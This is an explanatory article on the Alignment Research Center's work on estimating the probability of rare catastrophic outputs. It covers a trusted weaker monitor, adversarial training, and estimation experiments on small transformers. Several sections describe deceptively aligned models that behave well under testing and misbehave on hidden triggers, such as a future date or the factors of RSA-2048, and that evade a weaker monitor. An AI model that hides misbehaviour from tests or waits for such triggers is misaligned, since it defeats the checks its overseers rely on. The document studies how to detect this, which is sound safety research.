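The proposal assumes that $C$ has a reasonable chance of catching anything people would consider a catastrophe, and that developers can find a useful $M$ that almost never triggers $C$. Both assumptions are needed, because a detector that flags every action would meet only the first and one that flags nothing would meet only the second. ARC also assumes that $C$ takes too many resources to run on every output after release, since otherwise the developer could block whatever it flagged. Blocking can also be dangerous in an emergency that leaves no safe alternative.

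Nobody yet knows how to build a detector that meets both assumptions. In the Alignment Research Center's default design, a weaker AI that people trust examines the suggestions of the stronger AI, $M$. The weaker AI gets more time, can ask $M$ what each part of a plan is for, can run its own experiments, and flags anything it doesn't understand.

Even so, a much more capable $M$ might produce a harmful plan that the weaker system cannot recognise. If $M$ can identify such plans, it can cause a catastrophe while the estimated probability stays at zero. A detector with even a small chance of recognising each such plan would be far more useful, because the estimate would then be low but still higher than for a harmless model. The weaker system might also raise false alarms by misjudging certain harmless actions, much as image classifiers mislabel certain odd pictures. If $M$ produces those actions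 more often than a deceptive model slips up, the false alarms will make the slips undetectable in the estimate.

ARC did not prioritize this problem because it thought estimation was more likely to fail than specification. It hoped to strengthen an imperfect detector later by flagging actions that look harmless for unusual internal reasons. Until someone does that, the method estimates only the probability that $C$ fires, which may differ a lot from the probability of a catastrophe.

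### What adversarial training can miss

Developers already try to remove rare failures through *adversarial training*. A red team (people or programs acting as attackers) searches for inputs that cause bad behaviour, and the developer trains the model until those inputs no longer cause it. This process can miss catastrophic inputs, because ordinary users try things the red team did not think of and attackers may put more resources into the search. A capable model might also avoid bad behaviour whenever an input looks like a test.

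*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until its inputs convince it that the year is 2032. A red team can change the dates on newspaper articles, but the model may notice that other details don't fit, such as the name of the president. The team doesn't know who will be president in 2032, but it can write an article with blanks and fill them at random. If there are six blanks and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being filled convincingly, only one article in $10^{18}$ will convince the model, and the team will never draw it. But the distribution of randomly filled articles still contains it, so a good enough estimation method could assign the event a probability above zero.

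This makes the red team's job easier, since it only has to find a distribution that includes the trigger, rather than the trigger itself. ARC's methods would be one way to carry out *relaxed adversarial training*, an older proposal to replace the search for a concrete bad input with an easier problem. The developer adjusts $D$ to raise the estimated probability of catastrophe and trains $M$ to lower it.

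The estimate can be rough and still be useful. Suppose a deceptively aligned model is very good at recognising tests but mistakes one for a real opportunity once in a billion prompts. A red team that tries a million prompts has a 0.1% chance of catching it. If the model misbehaved at the same rate in deployment, it would do so about once a day at a billion requests a day. A benign model could produce a catastrophic plan only by accident, and the Alignment Research Center argues that such plans are too complex for this to happen at anything like the same rate. If the benign model's probability were $10^{-20}$, an estimate that was wrong by a factor of 1,000 in either direction would still distinguish the two models.

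### Passing a distribution through the network

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, called activations, and computes a new list from it. Ordinary testing sends one input at a time through the chain. ARC's *activation modelling* sends an approximate description of all the inputs at once. It assumes that $C$ is a neural network too, and attaches it to the end of $M$, which gives one longer network that outputs 1 exactly when the input is catastrophic. The procedure is then:

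1. Choose a family of distributions that is simple enough to calculate with, and describe $D$ by a member of it.
2. Work out what the next layer does to that distribution.
3. The result is usually too complicated to store, so replace it with the closest member of the family.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to the last layer, and read off the probability of the output 1.

If the family consisted of finite lists of inputs, every step would be exact, but the procedure would amount to ordinary testing. The answer could be above zero only if the list already contained a catastrophic input.

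In the *Gaussian version*, the family is the bell curve in many dimensions, which a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ fully describe. The covariance matrix records how much each activation varies and how each pair varies together. A typical layer first multiplies its input by a matrix of weights $W$ and adds a constant $b$. This turns the mean into $W\mu + b$ and the covariance into $W \Sigma W^{\top}$, with no approximation. The layer then applies a non-linear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. The result is no longer Gaussian. The method computes its mean and covariance and carries on with the Gaussian that shares them. For an activation with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, gives the new mean as

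$$\mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma) + \sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma),$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard bell curve and $\Phi(t)$ is the area under it to the left of $t$.

Replacing an activation's distribution with a Gaussian of the same mean and standard deviation can greatly underestimate the tail. If an activation is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 before the ReLU, it has mean 0.40 and standard deviation 0.58 afterwards. The Gaussian with those values puts about a quarter of its probability on negative numbers, which a ReLU never outputs. It also gives values above 3 a probability of about 4 in a million, when the true figure is 1,350 in a million, more than 300 times higher. The error is smaller when the next layer adds up many weakly related activations, because such sums tend towards a Gaussian.

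In other cases the calculation works much better than testing. Wu considers a network that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$ for a standard Gaussian input. The output is above zero only when $x$ exceeds 10, which has a probability of about $8 \times 10^{-24}$. A tester who draws samples will see only zeros and cannot tell this network from one that always outputs zero, whereas the formula gives the probability directly.

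The *independent-features version* uses a different family. It describes the activations as a weighted sum of fixed directions, or features, $v_1, \dots, v_m$:

$$\sum_j a_j v_j,$$

where each strength $a_j$ comes from its own distribution, independently of the others. A feature can therefore be off almost always and strong on the rare occasions when it is on, which a Gaussian cannot represent well.

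Researchers often find features in language models by training a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that describes each recorded activation using only a few features. But if none of the recorded inputs is catastrophic, the autoencoder will probably miss features that matter only in a catastrophe. The Alignment Research Center's version derives each layer's features from the previous layer's, using a calculated measure of mismatch instead of recorded data. In principle, an event too rare to appear in any sample could still affect the result.

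The measure of mismatch is an average, though, so it mostly rewards features that describe ordinary behaviour. A "lethality" feature might be very useful for estimating the risk of catastrophe but barely help describe a typical reply. ARC did not settle which measure would give such a feature enough weight.

### The presumption of independence

Both versions ignore relationships that are too complicated to track. ARC's general rule, the *presumption of independence*, is to treat quantities as unrelated until there is a specific reason to think otherwise. Mathematicians reason this way about unproved statements. A number near $N$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln N$, so if the primality of $x$ and of $x+2$ were unrelated, there would be roughly $N/(\ln N)^2$ pairs of primes two apart below $N$.

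Applied to a network, the rule can produce extremely small numbers. ARC imagines a detector that fires only if the action is "too large" in 20 particular directions at once. If the developer finds a feature responsible for each direction, and each feature is active one time in 100, the estimate is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{100}\right)^{20} = 10^{-40}.$$

A few thousand samples are enough to estimate each feature's probability, but the product of these probabilities is too small to measure by sampling. Multiplying them is valid only if the features are independent. If a single cause switched on all 20 features together, the probability would be one in 100, which is $10^{38}$ times higher than the product.

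Wu's thesis gives an example with a known answer, the number of ways to fill in a Sudoku grid so that each row, column and three-by-three block contains the digits 1 to 9 once. There are $(9!)^9$ ways to fill all nine blocks correctly. If the blocks are correct, any one row or column is also correct with a probability of about 0.0028. Treating the 18 rows and columns as independent gives an estimate of 15,218 grids, but the true number is about $7 \times 10^{21}$.

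Much of the error comes from counting redundant conditions. Three rows run through the same three blocks, so if the blocks and two of the rows are correct, the third row must be correct too. The same is true of columns. Only 12 of the 18 conditions therefore need a factor, and dropping the other six raises the estimate to about $3 \times 10^{19}$. That is still more than 200 times too low, but accounting for one relationship has removed most of the error. ARC hopes to improve its estimates for neural networks in the same way, by finding the relationships that matter and correcting for them.

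### Two flaws that ARC found

The Alignment Research Center regards layer-by-layer modelling as fundamentally flawed, and presented it mainly because it is easy to explain. One flaw is that the method discards information about how the network computed each activation. Suppose a function $h$ scrambles its input into a 0 or a 1 that looks like the result of a coin toss. The first layer outputs both $x$ and $h(x)$. The second layer computes $h(x)$ again and outputs 1 if the two results agree. They always agree, so the true probability of a 1 is 100%, but the method treats them as two separate coin tosses and estimates 50%. If the second layer instead raised an alarm when the results differed, the method would estimate a 50% chance of an alarm, even though the results can never differ.

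One repair is to model all the layers together and allow only combinations of activations that some real input could produce, but this brings back the original difficulty of finding catastrophic inputs. The estimate is then exact for some set of real inputs, so it can be above zero only if that set contains a catastrophic one. ARC illustrates this with a function on $N$ possible inputs. There is a 50% chance that it outputs 0 everywhere and a 50% chance that it outputs 1 on exactly one input, and it is computationally hard to tell which. A reasonable estimate of how often it outputs 1 is $1/(2N)$. The true value is either 0 or $1/N$, so no consistent description of the function gives this estimate.

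ARC concluded that estimates should probably come from summary quantities, such as averages and correlations, even if no actual distribution has exactly those values. Its later results use this approach.

### Correlations in the inputs

A former ARC researcher has raised objections that would apply even if the method handled the network perfectly. One concerns correlations in the inputs. Suppose the engineering assistant behaves catastrophically only when a project description is urgent to an extreme degree, involves dangerous materials and forbids outside review. In a sample of 10,000 descriptions, each property appears twice. If the properties are independent, all three coincide with a probability of

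$$\left(\tfrac{2}{10{,}000}\right)^3 = 8 \times 10^{-12}.$$

If the properties always occur together, the probability is 2 in 10,000, or 25 million times higher. Examining the model's internals can't establish which figure is right, because how often the properties occur together depends on the world that produces the descriptions.

If the three properties always occurred together, the sample would show it, because the same two descriptions would have all three. A weaker link is harder to detect. If a description with any one of the properties has a 1% chance of having the other two, the probability of catastrophe is 2 in a million. That is 250,000 times the independent estimate, yet a sample of 10,000 has only a 2% chance of containing a case. A developer who saw no overlap in the sample would have little reason to doubt the estimate of $8 \times 10^{-12}$.

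*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), written by an Alignment Research Center (ARC) researcher in a personal capacity, later suggested how to handle real data. It accepts that nobody can deduce from a model's weights how often people ask for homework help, so developers have to measure it. It considers this safe because the outside world, unlike the model's parameters, has not been optimised to look good to people and possibly to fool them. A developer could assume a general form for the input distribution, use samples to estimate its unknown values, and then calculate the model's behaviour on that distribution. In a simple case with a Gaussian whose mean is unknown, this makes better use of the samples than running each of them through the model. For the three properties, however, the assumed form would have to specify how often rare properties coincide, and the samples contain almost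 no information about that. By the researcher's account, ARC has spent very little time on these problems.

### Triggers that no test distribution contains

The former researcher's objection about unseen triggers concerns a model that misbehaves only after a signal nobody can produce in advance. Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, suggested the factors of RSA-2048 as such a signal. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that nobody has published. Checking a proposed pair takes one multiplication, but known methods cannot find the pair on present computers. A model could behave perfectly until the factors appear in its input, then misbehave, because their appearance would be evidence that its testing ended long ago.

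Filling the blank at random does not help, because a random number of the right length has a less than one in $10^{307}$ chance of being one of the two factors. Even a flawless method would produce an estimate that small, and training the model to reduce it would have no noticeable effect.

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) partial answer is that a developer can sometimes describe a distribution without being able to sample from it, as in "documents that contain the correct factors of RSA-2048". *Competing with sampling* (ARC, 2025) says that the method will need distributions of this kind. But someone has to think of the particular signal first. Instead of RSA-2048, a model could use another puzzle or a prediction about society that only it would make, and the 2024 proposal acknowledges that a red team unaware of the signal could not tell whether the model was safe.

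### Knowing as much as the model

ARC's broader reply to both objections is that the estimate needs only as much information as the model has. If the assistant's weights encode a link between urgency and dangerous materials, the method should find it there, and if they don't, the assistant cannot use the link in its planning either. Similarly, a model that expects a particular signal must contain some information about it, which the estimate should take into account.

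The Alignment Research Center (ARC) uses information from training to answer the objection that estimating tail risk is computationally impossible. Consider a model that behaves catastrophically whenever its input satisfies a certain logical formula. The formula has 100 clauses, each satisfied by seven of the eight possible combinations of three yes-or-no variables. Accurately estimating what fraction of inputs satisfy such a formula is infeasible in general. For a formula chosen at random, the estimate $(7/8)^{100}$, or about 1.6 in a million, is right on average. It could be far too low if training selected the formula because many inputs satisfy it, but training must then have used some information to make that selection. ARC therefore wants a second process that runs alongside training, uses a similar amount of computation, and records why the parameters took the values they did.

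The former researcher answers that "knows" has no clear meaning here. On one reading, it covers every expectation that training has built into the weights. A chatbot probably has no such expectation about how often odd prompts will provoke it into misbehaving, so a method that only has to match the chatbot's expectations could not predict that rate. On the other reading, it refers to something the model has worked out, such as a scheming model's estimate of how likely its signal is to appear. Extracting that estimate would be very useful, but it exists only in the episode where the model does its planning, and passing distributions through layers does not seem to be a way to extract it.

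The reply therefore limits how the estimate can be used. An estimate that is only as well informed as the model might expose a deliberate plan, but a developer could not quote it as a failure rate. It could still serve as a training signal, with the developer training the model to lower the estimate on every distribution the red team can devise. The estimate would have to be reliable in the cases that matter, because training would otherwise exploit its errors and leave the danger in place. The former researcher doubts that estimates will become that good. One test case is to give a chatbot ten random dictionary words and estimate how likely it is to write a reply of at least 100 words that ends in a particular threat. The chatbot could reach that ending by a huge number of routes, each unlikely in its own way, and if it can search the web, the probability also depends on what it finds there.

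### Estimates that match or beat sampling

In 2025 ARC turned to a more measurable goal, estimating a network's average output at least as well as random sampling does for the same amount of computing. The Alignment Research Center calls its conjecture the *matching sampling principle*. In simplified form, it states that for every kind of network there is an estimator which, given a short explanation of a particular network's structure, takes no longer than running $n$ samples and has a squared error no larger than

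$$\frac{\text{variance of the output}}{n}.$$

The estimator must also be *mechanistic*. ARC has not formally defined this term, but it means working from the structure of the network and never assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a structural argument predicts that a network nearly always outputs 0, and 100 test inputs all give 1. Sampling would put the average output close to 1. A mechanistic estimator would correct its estimate only for those 100 inputs until someone explained why the network outputs 1. This caution is appropriate for a model that may be behaving well only because it is being tested, though it can look perverse.

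Matching the accuracy of sampling is not enough for rare events. If the detector fires with probability $p$, the variance is about $p$, so the principle allows a squared error of $p/n$. An estimator that always returns zero has a squared error of $p^2$, which is smaller whenever $p$ is below $1/n$, so it meets the standard for rare events despite being useless. ARC expects an estimator that matches sampling on every network to do much better on highly structured ones. For instance, suppose the detector fires only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating each condition separately takes about three million samples in total and gives an estimate of $10^{-18}$, while direct sampling would need around $10^{18}$ samples.

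ARC first succeeded on a geometric problem: estimating the probability that a random direction falls on the chosen side of each of several random planes through the centre of a sphere. This equals the probability that a one-layer ReLU network with random weights outputs only zeros. The algorithm handles one plane at a time, keeping a polynomial that approximates the region left so far. ARC extended the approach to other problems, including random logical formulas.

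*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) covers deeper networks, specifically multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights and Gaussian inputs. In an MLP, every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. The paper's algorithm tracks *cumulants*, summary quantities that begin with the mean and the covariance. Cumulants of third and higher order are zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far the activations depart from one. Including them corrects some of the Gaussian version's error in the tails.

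For a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently small target error $\varepsilon$, they proved that the algorithm reaches a mean squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$ in time of order $n/\varepsilon^2$, where $n$ is now the width of the network. Sampling takes time of order $n^2/\varepsilon^2$, so the algorithm is faster by a factor of $n$. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLUs. At a width of 256, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

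They also tested rare events by estimating how often an output unit's value exceeded 3. The algorithm was given about as much computation as 5,695 samples require. With that many samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero for any probability below about 1 in 5,700. At probabilities 100 times lower, about 2 in a million, the algorithm's typical error was under 30%. It was more accurate than every other method they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower.

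This is good evidence that a calculation can detect events that testing would miss. Even for these simple networks, though, the result is an estimate, not a bound. The theorem limits the average error over random weights, so it guarantees nothing about any particular network, especially one that an adversary or a training process has selected.

Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026) also says that the methods break down as networks get deeper, and offers prizes for better ones. The first full phase used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep. In the blog post *predicting a network without running*, jamesrahenry, an entrant who placed 133rd of 311, reports that carefully designed sampling beat purely analytic formulas in that phase. At other sizes, the same entrant found that the formulas stayed ahead until about 24 layers at a width of 64,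 and until somewhere beyond 48 layers at a width of 1,024. If that is right, the next phase should have suited the formulas better, since its networks are 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

Trained networks are the larger obstacle, because every model that people use is one. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) explains that training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the present algorithm would ignore them. ARC plans to give the estimator advice about which cumulants to track, and to update that advice at each step of training. It believes it needs to follow the training process because, in the worst case, the finished weights could be so scrambled that no feasible analysis would reveal more about the network than its inputs and outputs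 do.

*A Mike's-Eye View*, by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reports that ARC does not yet have a single non-trivial example of this kind that it fully understands. The researcher's personal view is that continued failure to find one is "a huge red flag". The trained networks that ARC is studying are tiny. ARC's *AlgZoo* offers models with 8 to 1,408 parameters as hard test cases for explaining a network completely. Hilton reports that, on small trained language models, methods based on a cleverer form of sampling still give better estimates than methods based on the activations.

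## Measuring how often rare inputs trigger a chosen output

Hilton's comparison is based on a 2024 experiment that Wu and Hilton describe in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They tested whether the probability of a rare event in a trained network can be estimated from its activations, using small transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. The events were too rare for ordinary testing but just common enough to measure by brute force, so they could compare each estimate with a nearly correct answer, which nobody has for a catastrophe.

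### The experiment

The event occurs when a chosen target token gets the highest score, or *logit*, of any in the vocabulary, so the model outputs it.

Wu and Hilton defined eight input distributions. One consists of hexadecimal characters and another of pieces of Python code that end in a colon. A third starts with "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" and continues in capital letters and punctuation. Each token is independent of the others, so the distribution built from English words produces strings of unrelated words. The three models had one, two and four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens.

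For each distribution, they picked 256 target tokens at random from those with a true probability between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. They found the true probabilities by running $2^{32}$ inputs, about 4.3 billion, through the model. Each estimation method could use as much compute as about $2^{16}$ runs, or 65,536. With that many runs, ordinary sampling has about a 48% chance of producing a token of probability $10^{-5}$ at least once, and under a 0.01% chance for a token of probability $10^{-9}$.

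The reference values are not exact either. A token of probability $10^{-9}$ should appear about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so its measured probability has a standard error of about 48%, by Parulekar and Liu's calculation. For a token of probability $10^{-7}$, the error is 4.8%.

### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* draws inputs from a distribution in which the event is common, then corrects for the change. Let $D(x)$ be the probability of input $x$ under the original distribution and $Q(x)$ its probability under the new one. Let $h(x)$ be 1 if $x$ makes the model output the target token and 0 if it does not. Multiplying and dividing by $Q(x)$ leaves the event's probability $p$ unchanged:

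$$p = \sum_x D(x)\,h(x) = \sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{D(x)}{Q(x)}\,h(x).$$

The right-hand side is an average over inputs drawn from $Q$, with each input that triggers the event weighted by $D(x)/Q(x)$. The only condition is that $Q$ gives nonzero probability to every such input that can occur under $D$.

Suppose the event has a probability of one in a million, and $Q$ makes every triggering input 100,000 times more likely. The event then happens in 10% of draws, and each hit has a weight of $10^{-5}$. Out of 10,000 draws, about 1,000 will be hits, which gives an estimate of

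$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 10^{-5}}{10{,}000} = 10^{-6}.$$

The standard error is about 3% of the true value. Ordinary sampling would need roughly 1.1 billion draws to do as well.

This works so well because $Q$ favours all the triggering inputs equally. Now suppose that two kinds of input trigger the event, each with a probability of 5 in 10 million, and that $Q$ raises the first kind to 10% of draws but lowers the second to one in a billion. Nearly every run of 10,000 draws will miss the second kind and give an estimate of about half the true probability. About one run in 100,000 will include it, with a weight of 500, and give an estimate of about 5%. The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over all possible runs is exactly right, but a developer who does one run will almost certainly get an answer that is too low. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal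 and colleagues, 2026), which applies importance sampling to a model's answers, likewise warns that finding one input that causes a failure does not show how often the failure happens.

### Searching for inputs that trigger the token

Everything depends on choosing a good $Q$. *Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling* (ITGIS) adjusts each position in the input separately:

1. Draw some inputs and calculate the gradient of the target's logit. This approximates how much the logit would change if a given position held a different token.
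2. Average the gradients, so that each token $v$ has a score $s_i(v)$ at each position $i$.
3. Make high-scoring tokens more likely, using $Q_i(v) \propto D_i(v)\,e^{s_i(v)/T}$.
4. Draw inputs from $Q$, run the model on them and weight the hits.

The gradients come from inputs drawn from $Q$, so the scores and $Q$ have to be computed together. The temperature $T$ controls how far $Q$ departs from the original distribution. If one token scores 2 points higher than another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of about 7.4 at a temperature of 1 and about 55 at 0.5. A low temperature produces more hits but makes it easier to neglect some of the inputs that matter.

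Scoring positions separately fails when the model responds to combinations. Suppose the model outputs the target token only if the last two hexadecimal characters are the same. If those characters are random, every character scores the same on average, so the scores provide no basis for changing the distribution.

*Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling* (MHIS) deals with combinations by scoring the whole input with the target's actual logit, $M_t(x)$:

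$$Q(x) \propto D(x)\,e^{M_t(x)/T}.$$

There are far too many inputs to calculate this for all of them and then draw one. MHIS instead takes a random walk from input to input that, in the long run, visits each one in proportion to $Q$. At each step it picks a random position and proposes a new token there, favouring tokens that the gradient suggests will raise the logit. If $\phi(x' \mid x)$ is the probability of proposing input $x'$ from input $x$, the walk accepts the proposal with probability

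$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{Q(x')\,\phi(x \mid x')}{Q(x)\,\phi(x' \mid x)}\right).$$

The constant that would make $Q$ sum to 1 is unknown. It cancels in this ratio but not in the weights, so it must be estimated separately. The proposal step comes from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training).

### Extrapolating from activations

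The remaining two methods, which Wu and Hilton call *activation extrapolation*, fit a distribution to the model's behaviour on ordinary inputs and calculate how often the model would output the target token if the fit were correct. They don't need to find an input that triggers that output.

*Gaussian Logit Difference* (GLD) is a simple baseline. It measures how far the target's logit falls below the highest logit on each input, fits a Gaussian to these gaps, and uses it to estimate the probability that the gap closes to zero. If the gap averages 10 points with a standard deviation of 2, zero is five standard deviations below the mean, and the probability of reaching it is about 3 in 10 million. The estimate is very sensitive to the fit, and a standard deviation of 2.2 would make the probability nearly ten times higher.

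*Quadratic Logit Decomposition* (QLD) uses the list of activations just before the model calculates its logits:

1. Record these activations for $n$ random inputs, and rescale them so that they are uncorrelated and equally spread.
2. Find the smallest departure from the average activations that would make the target token win. Its direction is $d$.
3. Split each recorded list into a part $a$ along $d$ and a remainder $b$.
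4. Combine every $a$ with every $b$, which gives $n^2$ synthetic activations, and calculate the share that makes the target win.

Suppose the model produces the target output only when both parts, $a$ and $b$, are unusually large, and each is that large on one input in 1,000. Among 65,536 recorded inputs, about 65 have a large $a$, about 65 have a large $b$, and probably none has both. Pairing every $a$ with every $b$ gives 4.3 billion synthetic activations, of which around 4,300, or one in a million, are hits. Sorting the values of $a$ lets us count the hits without checking each combination.

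That answer is right only if $a$ and $b$ are independent. The method also works best when the two parts contribute about equally. If $a$ contributed nearly everything, the target might need a value of $a$ larger than any recorded, and recombining the recorded values could not produce one.

### Why importance sampling won, and why ARC wanted more

Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the *Itakura–Saito loss*. For a true probability $p$ and an estimate $\hat p$, it is

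$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1.$$

If the true probability is one in a million, an estimate ten times too low scores $10 - 2.3 - 1 = 6.7$, while an estimate ten times too high scores $0.1 + 2.3 - 1 = 1.4$. A correct estimate scores zero. The loss depends only on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate, so a tenfold error in a given direction counts the same at $10^{-9}$ as at $10^{-5}$. The loss is also a *proper scoring rule*, so a forecaster minimises the expected loss by reporting an honest best estimate.

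Importance sampling returns zero whenever it finds no hits, and an estimate of zero has an infinite loss. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted the estimates before scoring them, replacing each estimate $x$ with $ax^c + b$ and choosing $a$, $b$ and $c$ to fit the true probabilities. After this adjustment, a method that always returned zero would score as well as the best constant guess, so they used that guess to represent ordinary sampling.

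Both importance sampling methods beat QLD, which beat GLD. GLD was barely better than the best constant estimate. These differences varied a good deal in size across the eight distributions. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

Importance sampling has an advantage over extrapolation because it runs the model on every input it draws, so each hit is an input that does produce the target token. Extrapolation can go wrong whenever the activations do not have the assumed shape. With models this small and inputs made of independent tokens, the gradients apparently led to hits often enough for that advantage to be decisive.

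This was an awkward result for ARC, because an importance sampler has to find inputs that trigger the behaviour. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* points out that training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate is essentially adversarial training, the technique ARC hoped to improve on. Its example is a model that uses the SHA-256 hash function to scramble its input into a 256-bit number. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular hash, so importance sampling would return zero, but treating the hash as random gives a probability of $2^{-256}$, or about $10^{-77}$. A model that waits for a signal nobody can produce in advance would present the same difficulty.

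ARC says more advanced samplers might have beaten both of its own, but that it did not try them because it was more interested in activation extrapolation. It regards QLD as an early proof of concept.

### A scoring rule that accepts zero

In July 2026 Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison with a different scoring rule and a new method. They mainly criticised the earlier scoring for its adjustment $ax^c + b$. The constants come from the true probabilities, which a developer estimating a real risk would not have, so the adjusted scores can make a method look better than it would be in use. For example, if an importance sampler returns zero for half the tokens, the adjustment replaces each zero with a sensible number, but a developer would still have the zeros.

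Their replacement, the *Shifted-Power Bregman loss*, adds up a penalty over all the values between the truth and the estimate:

$$B = \int_{p}^{\hat p} \frac{t - p}{(t + \varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\, dt.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. At $\alpha = 1.5$, the penalties are almost equal for errors of the same factor, and above 1.5 the penalty is larger for underestimates. With $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\alpha = 2$, the formula is the Itakura–Saito loss. Parulekar and Liu multiply the result by $p^{\alpha - 2}$ so that a tenfold error gets about the same penalty at every level of rarity, and they include an optional extra weight for the rarest events.

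The table gives losses for a true probability of one in a million, with $\varepsilon = 3.5 \times 10^{-12}$, the value they used at $\alpha = 1.5$.

| Estimate | Itakura–Saito loss | New loss, $\alpha = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Infinite | 1,065 |
| 100 times too low | 94.4 | 16.2 |
| 10 times too low | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| 10 times too high | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| 100 times too high | 3.6 | 16.2 |

People have to choose $\alpha$, much as they have to choose a violation threshold. For audits of catastrophic risk, Parulekar and Liu suggest a value between 3 and 6. At 3, ignoring $\varepsilon$, a tenfold underestimate is penalised 100 times as heavily as a tenfold overestimate. That suits an auditor who can tolerate false alarms, but it also lets a method score well by consistently guessing too high.

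### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

Their new method is a form of *multilevel splitting*, which physicists developed for simulating rare events and which other researchers had already applied to image classifiers. It replaces one very unlikely event with a series of moderately likely ones. Let $s$ be a score that rises as a sample gets closer to the event, and let $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K$ be a series of levels, the last of which is the event itself. Then

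$$P(s \ge L_K) = P(s \ge L_1) \times P(s \ge L_2 \mid s \ge L_1) \times \cdots \times P(s \ge L_K \mid s \ge L_{K-1}).$$

For example, take 1,000 random samples and set the first level so that the top 100 pass. Discard the other 900 and copy the survivors until there are 1,000 samples again. The copies are identical, so move each one around at random, rejecting any move that would take it below the level. Then set the next level so that 100 of these pass, and continue. If six steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10, lead to the event, its probability is

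$$\left(\tfrac{1}{10}\right)^6 = 10^{-6}.$$

The procedure used 6,000 samples, plus the moves between levels. If the moves mix the samples well, the standard error is about 23%. Ordinary sampling would need more than 18 million samples to match that error.

Splitting requires a score that measures how close a failed sample came to triggering the event. Parulekar and Liu use the margin between the target token's logit and the highest other logit, so the event happens when the margin reaches zero. They also search over activations instead of text, because changing a word can make the margin jump, while activations are continuous and can shift by small amounts.

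The method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), starts with 2,000 recorded activations and keeps the top 40% at each level, so reaching a probability of $10^{-9}$ takes about 23 levels. Between levels, it proposes 900 small moves per sample, which combine random noise with a pull towards typical activations. The pull requires a formula for the distribution of activations, and the method uses Student's $t$-distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the Gaussian. The estimate is therefore a probability under the fitted formula rather than under the distribution of real inputs.

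The heaviness of the tails can greatly affect the estimates. On the hexadecimal distribution, Parulekar and Liu tried several versions of the formula on 12 target tokens in the two-layer model and counted the estimates that were at least 1,000 times too low. A Gaussian gave such estimates for 11 tokens, their default tails for one, and even heavier tails for none. On the Python and English distributions, the choice of tails made little difference.

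### What the new comparison found

The table shows the average loss at $\alpha = 1.5$, where lower is better.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 |
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 |
| Splitting (GA-AMLS) | 17 | 51 | 28 |

Importance sampling now comes last, because it often found no triggering input for the rarest tokens and its resulting estimates of zero were left unchanged. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the public code for QLD that made it reject some valid candidates for the direction $d$. The fix improved QLD's results, so the reversal does not come from the scoring alone. ARC's preferred type of method looks better than it did in 2024.

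QLD's estimates were consistently too high, and the error was largest for the rarest tokens. This is likely because QLD assumes independence. Rescaling the activations removes correlation, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are each extreme on one input in 1,000, with a random sign, but never on the same input. They are uncorrelated, but recombining them as if they were independent makes both extreme in one activation in a million, when the true rate is zero.

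The splitting method was less biased than QLD, but its error varied more from one token to the next. Across the settings that Parulekar and Liu tested, the standard deviation of its error was between 0.7 and 3.1 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.6 to 1.8 for QLD. A developer would not discover a large error by repeating the run, because the error comes mostly from the fitted formula rather than from chance. Five runs on the same token typically agreed to within about a quarter, even when all five were far from the truth.

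Which method is best depends on how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates. At $\alpha = 2$, QLD did best on all three models, with an average loss of 8 against 670 on the one-layer model, because overestimates are penalized only lightly. At $\alpha = 1.5$, the two methods nearly tied on the two-layer model because the splitting method did very badly on the hexadecimal distribution. On the other seven distributions, its average loss was 19 and QLD's was 52.

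Noise in the reference values complicates the ranking further. When Parulekar and Liu left out the tokens with the fewest reference hits, the splitting method no longer beat QLD on every model. It still beat QLD on all three models for tokens with probabilities of roughly 1 to 5 in 100 million. QLD was better on the two- and four-layer models for the most common tokens, those with probabilities above about 5 in 10 million.

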